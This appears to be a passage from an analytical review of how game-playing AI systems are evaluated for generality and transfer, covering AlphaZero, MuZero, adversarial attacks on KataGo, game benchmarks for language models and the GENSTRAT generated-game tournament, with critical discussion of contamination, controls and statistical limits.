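To teach AlphaZero a new board game, someone would have to program the rules and design these descriptions. This would probably take little work, because Silver and colleagues found that many reasonable descriptions worked. When they replaced the grids for chess and shogi moves with a simple list, training was slightly slower but the result was almost the same.

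The evidence for the algorithm is strong within these limits. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, was designed for Go and turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't affect the rules of Go. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction, so Silver and colleagues removed the feature. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The method also worked in two games with very different pieces and rules. AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games to Stockfish and only 8 of 100 shogi games to the champion program Elmo.

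All three games, however, belong to the same class, with opposing players, no chance and no hidden information, so the results don't extend to games such as poker. The paper's summary says the algorithm can reach superhuman play in "many challenging domains", but the experiments cover only three. *Learning to Play* more precisely describes the result as a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games".

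### MuZero

MuZero does without one of the things built into AlphaZero, the rules used in the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a neural network that works in three steps:

1. It converts the board or screen into a list of numbers.
2. For any move the search wants to consider, it predicts the next list of numbers and any immediate reward.
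3. From each list, it estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

The search then uses these predictions. During training, MuZero plays real games and adjusts all three steps together so that the predictions fit the rewards, the results and the moves its search rated highest. The lists of numbers only have to lead to good predictions, so they may not describe the board in a way that a person could read.

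MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, was slightly stronger at Go, and set new records for the mean and median scores on the 57 Atari games. Its range is much wider than AlphaZero's because it includes video games seen only as pixels. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues changed some settings between the board games and Atari. For example, MuZero simulated 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and it measured its prediction errors differently.

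Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules". It learned how each game behaves through extensive practice at that game, up to 20 billion frames in Atari, so the phrase does not mean that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game on first playing it. They left games of chance for later work because MuZero predicts only one outcome for each move, and a footnote excludes games with hidden information, such as poker.

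### Language models in famous games

A language model can play several games without retraining, so tests of language models can support a different kind of claim. In Kaggle Game Arena, a competition Google announced in 2025, every model plays every other, and the results determine a separate ranking for each game. The competition began with chess and launched with a knockout tournament between eight models, which Google treated as an exhibition that didn't affect the ranking. This was sensible, since one unlucky match eliminates a player in that format.

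On February 2, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two new games, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them, while the werewolves try to mislead them. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, and the final poker ranking was due two days later.

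Three games is a small set, but these differ from one another much more than AlphaZero's three. Chess has no hidden information, poker adds hidden cards and chance, and Werewolf adds teams and conversation. Each game has its own ranking, so readers can see whether a model is good at all of them. Kelly calls the platform "independent", although Google runs the competition and Google's models lead it. But Google has published the code for the games and the harnesses, so outsiders can check whether they favor any model.

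Tests on famous games are especially prone to contamination when the player is a language model. DQN and AlphaZero don't have this problem because they start with random networks and learn only from play, but their developers may still adjust the method until it works on the known games.

Game Arena guards against memorization mainly through live play against changing opponents, which in chess soon reaches positions that aren't in recorded games. In poker the cards change with every hand, although a model may still have memorized published advice on which hands to play. A Werewolf conversation depends on what the other players say, so no model can have memorized it. The models' written reasoning about pawn structure and king safety, which Kelly offers as evidence of strategic thinking in chess, is weak evidence because a model repeating chess books would use the same terms.

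*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo et al., 2026) tested 13 models on six popular video games, including platform games, puzzles and detective stories. Recall is a greater risk here than in Game Arena because a detective story has the same solution every time, and a model that has seen a walkthrough may already know it. The benchmark includes measures against contamination and standardizes prompts so that no model benefits from a lucky wording.

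Hu and colleagues' harness has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, and testers can switch each one on or off. To test perception, for example, they can compare how a model plays when it reads the screen itself with how it plays when software describes the screen for it. If the model does much better with the description, its problem was seeing the game, not planning its moves. Hu and colleagues found that the models had trouble both extracting information from images and reasoning about space, time and long histories. The games remained difficult for all 13 models but separated the stronger ones from the weaker.

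### How strong a claim each record supports

The table compares these records by what carried over from game to game.

| Record | The same in every game | Different for each game | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | method and settings | trained network | one method, retrained for each game |
| Agent57 | method, including automatic adjustment | trained network | one method, retrained for each game |
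| AlphaZero | method and nearly all settings | rules, descriptions of positions and moves, trained network | one method, retrained for each game |
| MuZero | method and many settings | trained network, some settings | one method, retrained for each game |
| Game Arena | trained model | harness | one trained system that plays many games |
| lmgame-Bench | trained model | harness | one trained system that plays many games |

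The language models have the stronger claim to breadth, but AlphaZero plays far better chess. None of these records is evidence of how well a system would play games it has not seen. A language model's training data already includes the rules of chess, and MuZero practised every game it was tested on.

### The case for fixed sets

Unlike secret sets of games, fixed sets let researchers repeat old experiments. Toromanoff and colleagues could correct years of claims about superhuman play because everyone had used the same games. But the comparisons are reliable only if the test conditions match. When the team retested Rainbow with sticky actions and Machado and colleagues' other rules, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the way from random play to the world record. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow when both are tested under the same conditions.

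Fixed sets also make failures hard to ignore. Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing stayed in the set for years while programs failed at them, and Badia and colleagues built Agent57 largely to handle the exploration and delayed rewards that those games involve. Some of the resulting methods have uses outside games. For example, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that adapted MuZero to control the data rate in VP9 video compression. This supports the claim that the algorithm is general, though it still had to be trained for the new task.

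A fixed set can provide some evidence about new games if developers don't use part of it until final testing. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues proposed using five games for tuning and 50 others for testing. Five years later, Machado and colleagues found that researchers followed this rule inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the entire set, and others tuned them separately for each game.

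## Training experiments: altered games and games held out of training

A system's score on the games it trained on can't show whether what it learned would work in an altered or different game. To test this, researchers either alter a game the system has mastered and test the system again, or train a system on some games and test it on others.

Each design needs a control. An altered game may be harder than the original, so a lower score means little unless people are tested on the same change. With held-out games, a good score may come from the amount of training, or from a language model's training before the games were introduced. The best comparison is an identical system trained from scratch on the new game, with the same data and computing power. If the system started as a language model, the test should also include that model without the game training.

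Transfer can also be classified by distance as near, middle or far. Near transfer is to new levels or small variations of a familiar game, as when a player who learns what a mushroom does in Super Mario uses this on the next level. Middle transfer is to a new game of the same genre, as when a player who has mastered one platform game learns another faster. Far transfer is to a game of another class, as from chess to poker. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes generalizing within a domain from generalizing across domains.

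### New levels of a familiar game

Near transfer has by far the most evidence, because a program can generate as many new levels as an experiment needs. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found a large gap between scores on training levels and on new levels in four games. The networks had learned which action to take in familiar situations without learning general concepts of the game.

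CoinRun, a platform game from 2019, could generate large separate sets of training and test levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended it into Procgen, a collection of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For each game they trained systems on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Every system trained for 200 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed. Systems with few training levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The number needed depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found 1,000 levels sufficient in MiniGrid, a set of simpler tasks.

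In many Procgen games, scores on the training levels also rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size, even though the system had more levels to learn in the same time. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that what a system learned on some levels helped it with others.

An experiment by Cobbe and colleagues is also relevant to the Atari records. They trained systems on levels that always came in the same order, with a new level only after the system had completed the last. The systems became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the levels came in random order, the systems proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

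Testing a system on varied levels can reveal that it depends on a feature only if that feature varies between levels. For example, if a coin is at the right-hand end of every level, a system that has learned to run right will look as if it has learned to fetch the coin.

### Easier games and lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by changing values in the console's memory during play. Most of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars.

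A system trained on Pong can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so a system can work out the ball's height from the paddle's position. In an altered version of the game, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is moving toward the system. This would hardly affect a person who watches the ball, but systems that depend on the paddle play worse.

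Blüml and colleagues tested DQN and several later programs on 17 games with about 30 variations, and every program's average score fell on the altered versions. They also recruited about 130 people for 15 of the games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the altered version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the programs that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its score in 10 of these 15 games.

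This is strong evidence that the programs relied on shortcuts, since greater difficulty can't explain why they failed to cross a road with no moving cars. But the comparison with people exaggerates the difference. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most programs did worse on them. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the programs' networks stayed fixed. And because everyone played the original first, some of the rise in people's scores may come from practice. IMPALA's average over all the variations was still above the level of the human experts used as a standard, so the paper's title overstates its results.

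Programs that first convert the screen into a list of objects did better. One type, which then chooses its moves with decision trees, lost only about 20% overall. Color changes hardly affected the object-based programs, but many gameplay changes still hurt their performance, so poor vision was only part of the problem.

For language models, the corresponding shortcut is recall from contaminated training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested for this with a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap starting squares. The model reads a four-move opening and decides whether all the moves are legal. In one example, White moves the piece on f1 diagonally to e2. This is legal in ordinary chess, where the piece is a bishop, but illegal in the altered game, where it is a knight.

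The researchers also asked the models where the bishops start in the altered game. This is a useful control because a model that answers correctly but still misjudges the openings has understood the change and failed to apply it. Models of that time did consistently worse on altered versions of familiar tasks than on the originals. Today's models are far stronger, so the old scores are weak evidence of how they would do, but the test is still an easy way to separate reasoning from recall.

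### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

An experimenter can also keep the rules the same and change the opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

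In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't recognize the danger in time. The attack could still succeed when KataGo's search was increased to ten million positions per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) also reports that one of its authors, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

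Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, training new attackers to defeat each one. For one defense, KataGo's developer had added practice games that start from ring positions. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but a new version of the attack won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used a different trick, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, and its training used 6% as much computing power as KataGo's.

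For the second defense, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and trained it from scratch. It lost 78% of games to an attacker at the same number of positions per move.

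With the defenses, successful attacks required more resources. One new attacker won 81% of games against the second defense when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily learn to avoid the ring trick, and that the variations that beat the retrained programs look similar to people. KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents, who almost never create such positions.

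### New games of a familiar kind

There is much less evidence about middle transfer. The main recent projects are the game-playing systems *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025), Game-TARS and NitroGen, which together report numerical results for only ten held-out games. An earlier system, AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), belongs between near and middle transfer.

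| System | Trained on | Held out | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | generated tasks in one 3D world | hand-written tasks in that world | trained human players | adapts about as fast |
| SIMA 2 | 7 commercial games and 3 research environments | the Viking game ASKA; Minecraft | its predecessor, SIMA 1 | over 10 points more success in each |
| Game-TARS | about 500 games | 4 browser games, a shooter, a 3D simulator | novices; leading language models | beat novices in 2 browser games, and the models in almost all shooter maps |
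| NitroGen | over 1,000 games | 1 game at a time, then fine-tuning on it | the same network from scratch | 10% and 25% more tasks completed |

AdA plays in XLand, a 3D world that software fills with terrain, objects and goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reported that agents trained in the first version of XLand failed catastrophically on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which were also impossible for people. The version for AdA adds rules such as "when the yellow sphere is near the black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears", and can hide some of them from the player. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network doesn't change during the test. It therefore has to discover the rules by experiment, and the Adaptive Agents Team found that it does so within minutes.

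XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but they all combine the same kinds of objects, goals and rules. AdA's results on the held-out tasks therefore show that it can handle new combinations of familiar parts, but not how it would perform in a different game.

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's language model Gemini trained to control games with a keyboard and mouse. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. SIMA 1 was not built on Gemini, so part of this gain may come from what Gemini had already learned about Minecraft from the internet. The game ASKA is a better test in this respect, because it came out in 2024 and people have written much less about it.

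Comparing SIMA 2 with Gemini without the game training would show how much that training contributed. The SIMA Team reports this comparison for the ten training environments, where the Gemini version underlying SIMA 2 succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and a larger version in 7.0%. The game training was clearly necessary, although some of what it taught may have been the basic skill of giving keyboard and mouse commands. The same comparison on ASKA and Minecraft would be more informative about transfer.

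The team also tested people who had never played the two held-out games. These players succeeded on selected tasks about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results, because people often failed by running out of time, while SIMA 2 failed by exploring badly. A longer time limit would probably have helped people more than SIMA 2.

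After its game training, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test, in relative terms. The team calls these losses modest, but they show that a system can become broader in games while getting weaker in other areas.

*Game-TARS* reports an experiment on whether training on other games improves performance in Minecraft, which was also in the training data. Adding a large amount of data from other games raised the success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding captioned images, videos and records of other computer work raised it to 72%. These gains are large, but the extra data also meant more training. A control with an equal amount of extra Minecraft data would show how much of the improvement came from variety.

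NitroGen's experiment has the right control, as the table shows. Magne and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger in the 3D action role-playing game because NitroGen's training included more games like it. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the training video. The figure of 1,000 games overstates the variety of that video, because 15 games have more than 1,000 hours each, together over 15,000 of the 40,000 hours. Magne and colleagues acknowledge that the collection favors action games and that NitroGen may do worse at strategy games.

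### From simple games to mathematics

Some researchers hope that skills learned in games will transfer well beyond them. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. It then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not part of this training. The table shows average scores.

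| Model | Before | After self-play | After imitating a stronger model's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and colleagues argue that games teach ways of reasoning, such as going through cases one by one, that also work in mathematics. When they replaced self-play with other opponents, training against random moves failed and training against a fixed language model gave smaller gains, so familiarity with the games alone was not enough to produce the full gains.

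Self-play may instead mostly teach a base model to reason step by step and give a usable answer, as many other kinds of training do, so that it can show abilities it already had. This explanation fits the pattern of gains better. The first three models are base models, which have mainly learned to continue text, and they gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two had already learned to follow instructions or solve problems, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4.

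The game results support the same conclusion. Against the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player making random moves. It probably often failed to give a legal move, since a model that understood the games but played them badly should at least have matched random play. At Pig, a dice game not used in training, it won 0.2% of games. Training on any one of the three games raised this to about 98%, and an instruction-tuned model with no training on these games also won 98%. Across six games, the instruction-tuned model won 57.6% on average, close to the 59.5% for the model trained on all three games.

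Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a base model the same amount of practice at answering simple questions in the required format. If its mathematics scores rose as much as those of the game-trained model, little of the improvement would be due to the games.

### Transfer between classes of games

Liu and colleagues also provide rare direct evidence of far transfer between games. Kuhn poker is the only one of their first two games with hidden cards and chance. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

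| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 56.6% | 24.4% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained on the negotiation game | 27.7% | 16.8% |
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% |

Training on tic-tac-toe barely helped at poker, where the model still played worse than random. Training on poker helped more at tic-tac-toe, but the model played only slightly better than random. The model trained on all three games won more than half its games at both tic-tac-toe and poker, but it had practised both. This shows why a good average over several games is not evidence of far transfer if the system trained on all of them. The models were small and the games tiny, so these results may not hold for the largest models.

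A convincing experiment would train one copy of a large model only on games without hidden information, and another copy for as long on unrelated material. Both would then play card games that neither had practised. If the first copy did better, the experimenters could credit its training on games, because both copies would have started with the same knowledge and had the same amount of extra training.

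Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues have proposed a much broader test, described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. A system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store with no earlier training on them and no more practice than a person needs. These lists include card games, puzzles and shooters, so passing would require transfer across classes of games. But contamination would make the ban on earlier training hard to enforce for language models.

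## Newly generated games with stated rules

A tester can avoid much of the contamination problem by creating games after a language model's training has ended and giving the model the full rules at the start of play. The model then can't have memorized how to win them. Software can generate any number of such games, so the tester can replace a set once it becomes widely known.

A game with new rules may still have a familiar winning strategy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark can rule out all help from related games. In one computer-generated game, called Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They may never claim a square next to a claimed one, and a player who can't move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves on the other side. This strategy works in many older games,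 so a model may know it without having seen Isolation. Creating new games stops a model from recalling a solution, but the model can still reuse ideas. Reusing ideas in unfamiliar situations is a large part of what people mean by general ability, so allowing it is not a flaw in the design.

### Games written by a language model

Isolation comes from gg-bench, which Verma, Huang and colleagues built almost entirely with a language model and described in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025). OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules of 1,000 two-player games and then programmed each one, at a total cost of $1,162. The team trained a neural network opponent for each game through a million steps of self-play. During a match, the opponent simulates 100 continuations before every move.

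Only 126 games passed the team's checks. The team discarded games that crashed or never ended. They also compared versions of the opponent saved at different points in training, and dropped a game unless one version beat another more than 80% of the time. They used the loser of the most lopsided pairing as the official opponent, so at least one player is known to be able to beat it. The checks raised the share of games about numbers from 20% to 37% and lowered the share of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because combat is harder to program correctly. A gg-bench score therefore measures performance on the kinds of games that o1 could program without errors.

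Each language model received the rules, the position and a list of legal moves, and played every game 30 times. Ordinary models such as GPT-4o won between 7% and 9.5% of their games. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won between 31% and 36%. This difference is good evidence that explicit reasoning helps in unfamiliar games, because recall can't easily explain it. The low win rates are weaker evidence that the models played badly, because their opponents had practised for a million steps and the models hadn't practised at all. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

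Verma and colleagues expect stronger models to write harder games. When they repeated the process with the weaker GPT-4o writing the games, only 10 of 1,000 survived, and eight of those were almost identical to tic-tac-toe. This supports their expectation, but it also shows that a language model may reproduce games from its training data, which brings back part of the contamination problem.

### Games assembled from parts

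*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) creates its games with an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program combines parts such as dealing, betting, peeking at cards and swapping them. Each part comes with its own written rules, so the program can also assemble the rulebook. A single number, the seed, identifies each game. All the games in the main test are two-player betting games with hidden cards and opposed interests.

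Many random combinations make poor games, so the program tries each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if any of these is true:

- Players make more than ten moves each on average.
- More than 40% of the game's conditions are nearly always or nearly never met (over 85% or under 15% of the time).
- More than 20% of its phases occur in fewer than 5% of plays.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the plays that have a winner.
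- The rulebook contains a branch that can never happen.

Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed.

The game with seed 4643 uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 in the pot and receive three cards. Certain hands secretly give a player a title, such as Scout, and let them look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first round of betting, players can bet any amount. If the game continues to a second round, each player may first look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both players then draw a card. After the betting, some hands trigger further choices, such as whether to swap a random card with the opponent. The player with the higher total wins. A pair of jacks adds 3 points to the total, and each king subtracts 3.

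Under these rules, a king is worth only 13 − 3 = 10 points, the same as a ten, although poker players are used to valuing kings highly. The optional peek is worthless because the players draw the last two cards in the deck immediately afterwards. Each player then holds four of the eight cards and knows that the opponent has the other four. A model can't have read any of this before and has to work it out from the rules.

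### Five measured features

To describe how the games differ, Shadarevian and colleagues measure five features by simulation, without using any language model:

- *State space* is the number of distinct situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between moves depends on things the player doesn't know yet, such as later play and hidden cards.
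- *Opponent dependence* is how much that comparison changes from one opponent to another.
- *Precision* is how much a player loses by choosing a neighboring move, such as a slightly larger bet, instead of the best one.
- *Information* is how much a player loses by ignoring their own cards.

Temporal contingency is the share of the variance in results that is due to the combination of move and circumstances, rather than to either alone. Suppose betting wins 4 chips in good circumstances and nothing in bad ones, checking wins 2 chips either way, and both circumstances are equally likely. Each move averages 2 chips, so the move alone accounts for none of the variance. The average over the two moves is 3 chips in good circumstances and 1 in bad ones, so circumstances alone account for a variance of 1. The total variance is 2, which leaves 1 for the combination, and the score is 1/2. If betting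 always won 2 chips more than checking, the score would be 0.

A game can score high without requiring players to plan ahead, despite what the measure's name suggests. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game consisting of one guess about an unseen coin gets the maximum score of 1.

They chose 50 of the 2,000 games to spread the selection as widely as possible over six preliminary measures. This gives unusual games more weight than a random draw would. The overall results therefore describe performance across an even spread of games, which may differ from performance on the games the program typically produces.

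### The tournament

Twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches. Opponents played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that neither benefited from better cards. Shadarevian and colleagues then gave each model a strength, measured in chips per game, so that the difference between two models' strengths comes as close as possible to the average margin between them. The twelve strengths add up to zero, and the table shows seven of them.

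| Model | Strength, all 50 games | Strength, eight hardest | Change with temporal contingency | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 | +0.37 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 | +0.37 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 | +0.14 | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 | −0.32 | 0.17 |
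| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 | −0.63 | 0.35 |

No model gave an unusable answer in more than 0.33% of its moves, so trouble with the answer format can't explain the differences.

GPT-6 Astra's first place is weak evidence that it is the best player. Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September 2026, and each played only three to five opponents. Astra about broke even with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and beat Llama by 3.20 chips per game, exactly as expected of a model as strong as GPT-5.4. Its lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from 100 deals against Claude Fable 5.1, which it won by an average of 0.84 chips. The first version of *GENSTRAT* came out in May, so it is less certain that the games are newer than these three models' training data.

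The gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips per game on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Llama's sharp drop on hard games explains only part of this, since the gap between Astra and Qwen also more than doubles. The comparison is partly circular, because Shadarevian and colleagues combined the five features into one difficulty score by giving the most weight to those that best separated the models. To check for this, they set the weights using half of the games and applied them to the other half, and the gap still grew to 5.2 chips.

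Higher stakes explain more of the effect. When the team adjusted for how much payoffs vary in each game under random play, the gap on the hard games was 1.35 times the overall gap, compared with 1.7 times when measured in chips. With the strictest adjustment, it was 1.12 times. Hard games still separate the models better, but perhaps only slightly.

### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile reports how a model's performance changes with each feature of the games, in place of one overall score. Shadarevian and colleagues calculate it with a regression that predicts a model's strength in each game from all five features at once. The fourth column of the table shows that when a game's temporal contingency is one standard deviation higher, GPT-5.4's strength rises by 0.37 chips and Qwen's falls by 0.32. These figures are relative to the other models, so GPT-5.4 may well play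 such games worse than simple ones, as long as its rivals' play worsens more.

Of the 60 results (twelve models times five features), 11 are statistically significant, and six of those concern temporal contingency. The team also looked for patterns shared by the models and found only one that noise couldn't explain, which largely follows temporal contingency. So the five-number profiles mostly show that strong models outperform weaker ones when the best move depends on unknowns.

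A profile can also mislead about the cause of a weakness. Much of Llama's apparent trouble with large games may come from their longer rulebooks. Its strength falls by 0.51 chips for each standard deviation of state space, but by only 0.20 after controlling for rulebook length.

Two models with the same profile can still differ in how predictable they are. Shadarevian and colleagues fit a smooth surface to each model's strength over the five features, predicting every game from the other 49. They call the leftover variation "local jaggedness":

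J = √(variance of the prediction errors − average sampling variance)

J is 0 if the difference is negative. Its unit is the standard deviation of a game's payoff under random play. A high value means that the model does much better or worse on some games than on others with similar features, so its results are a poor predictor of how it will do on the next game. The measure can't yet resolve differences below about 0.1, so only Llama clearly stands out. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 0.00 doesn't prove that it performs evenly across games, because it faced only one opponent in most of them.

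### Play against the equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against them, to get an absolute standard as well as a ranking. The five frontier models broke even, with an average result of −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

The team also examined 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games and measured how often a model chose a move that loses nothing if the rest of the deal follows the equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra did so 99.1% of the time. This rate is much better evidence of the model's skill than its first place in the tournament, because the rate doesn't depend on which opponents the model met.

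A strategy can break even against an equilibrium player and still be easy to exploit, as "always rock" is in rock-paper-scissors. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is a move that a perfect player would never make, and it loses chips even against an equilibrium player. A frequency mistake is making a move too often or too rarely when a perfect player would make it some of the time, and it loses no chips until an opponent notices and exploits it.

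The models make mistakes in how often they choose each move. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium requires a mix of moves, and the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer. They estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from this against Astra and 0.06 against the top models on average, but the estimate assumes that the model plays all its other moves perfectly.

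A more serious limitation is the size of the solved games. The team could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, so "plays at the equilibrium" applies mainly to small games. Provost and colleagues tested language models on full-size poker, having each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that closely approximates equilibrium play. The results were very different, with even the best model, GPT-5.3, losing 160 mbb per hand. GPT-5.4, which came second in the GENSTRAT tournament, lost 178. For comparison, Libratus beat its four professionals by 147.

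Texas hold'em is among the most discussed games on the internet, yet the models did worse at it than at small games nobody had seen before. The reasons include weak strategy and simple mistakes, such as GPT-5.3 confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits in about 2% of hands. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier. Losses have shrunk quickly since GPT-4, which lost 1,362 mbb per hand, so newer models may do considerably better.

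### Does the ranking carry over to other games?

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the ranking from the 50 games predicts results elsewhere. They report rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| New games | Rank correlation with the 50 games |
|---|---|
| Ten more betting games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
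| Six games of other kinds, individually | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, pooled | 0.95 |

The team recorded its predictions for the ten new betting games before any match took place. The other six games are three card games (about secret goals, drafting and bluffing), a board game with a partly hidden map, a market in which firms compete repeatedly, and a negotiation over a contract. In the market and the negotiation, the players' interests are only partly opposed.

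The correlations are less precise than they seem. Five of the ten models tested are strong and five are clearly weaker. A ranking that separated these two groups correctly but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76 with the original. Several of the six games therefore show little more than that strong models beat weak ones. The pooled result is better than this, mainly because Astra stays at the top, Claude Fable 5.1 stays last among the strong models, and Llama stays at the bottom.

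Pooling also hides differences between classes of games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. Someone choosing a model for card games would learn more from those three results than from the pooled ranking.

The models' order could also stay the same from game to game because some models are better at everything. To test this explanation, the team used LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with the pooled results of the six games. After the team controlled for LMArena, the correlation between the 50 games and the six others was still 0.90, so the 50 games seem to measure something more specific than general quality. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00, so the extra information could be modest.

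Even with this control, the old and new games all run on the same software and come with long rulebooks in a similar style, so part of the correlation may reflect skill at reading such rulebooks. Six games by unrelated designers, run on different software, would be a stronger test.

Nobody has computed equilibrium play for the six games, so the results show which models are better but not how good they are.

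### Errors in new rulebooks

A generated game may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, because it hasn't had the centuries of testing that famous games have had. Reviewers found that 34 of the 50 GENSTRAT rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as when a player pays a hidden cost. One programming error affected about 1% of matches. Shadarevian and colleagues replayed the most affected games with corrected rules, and no model moved by more than one rank. Such errors are unlikely to favor any model, because both players read the same rulebook and each model plays both seats.

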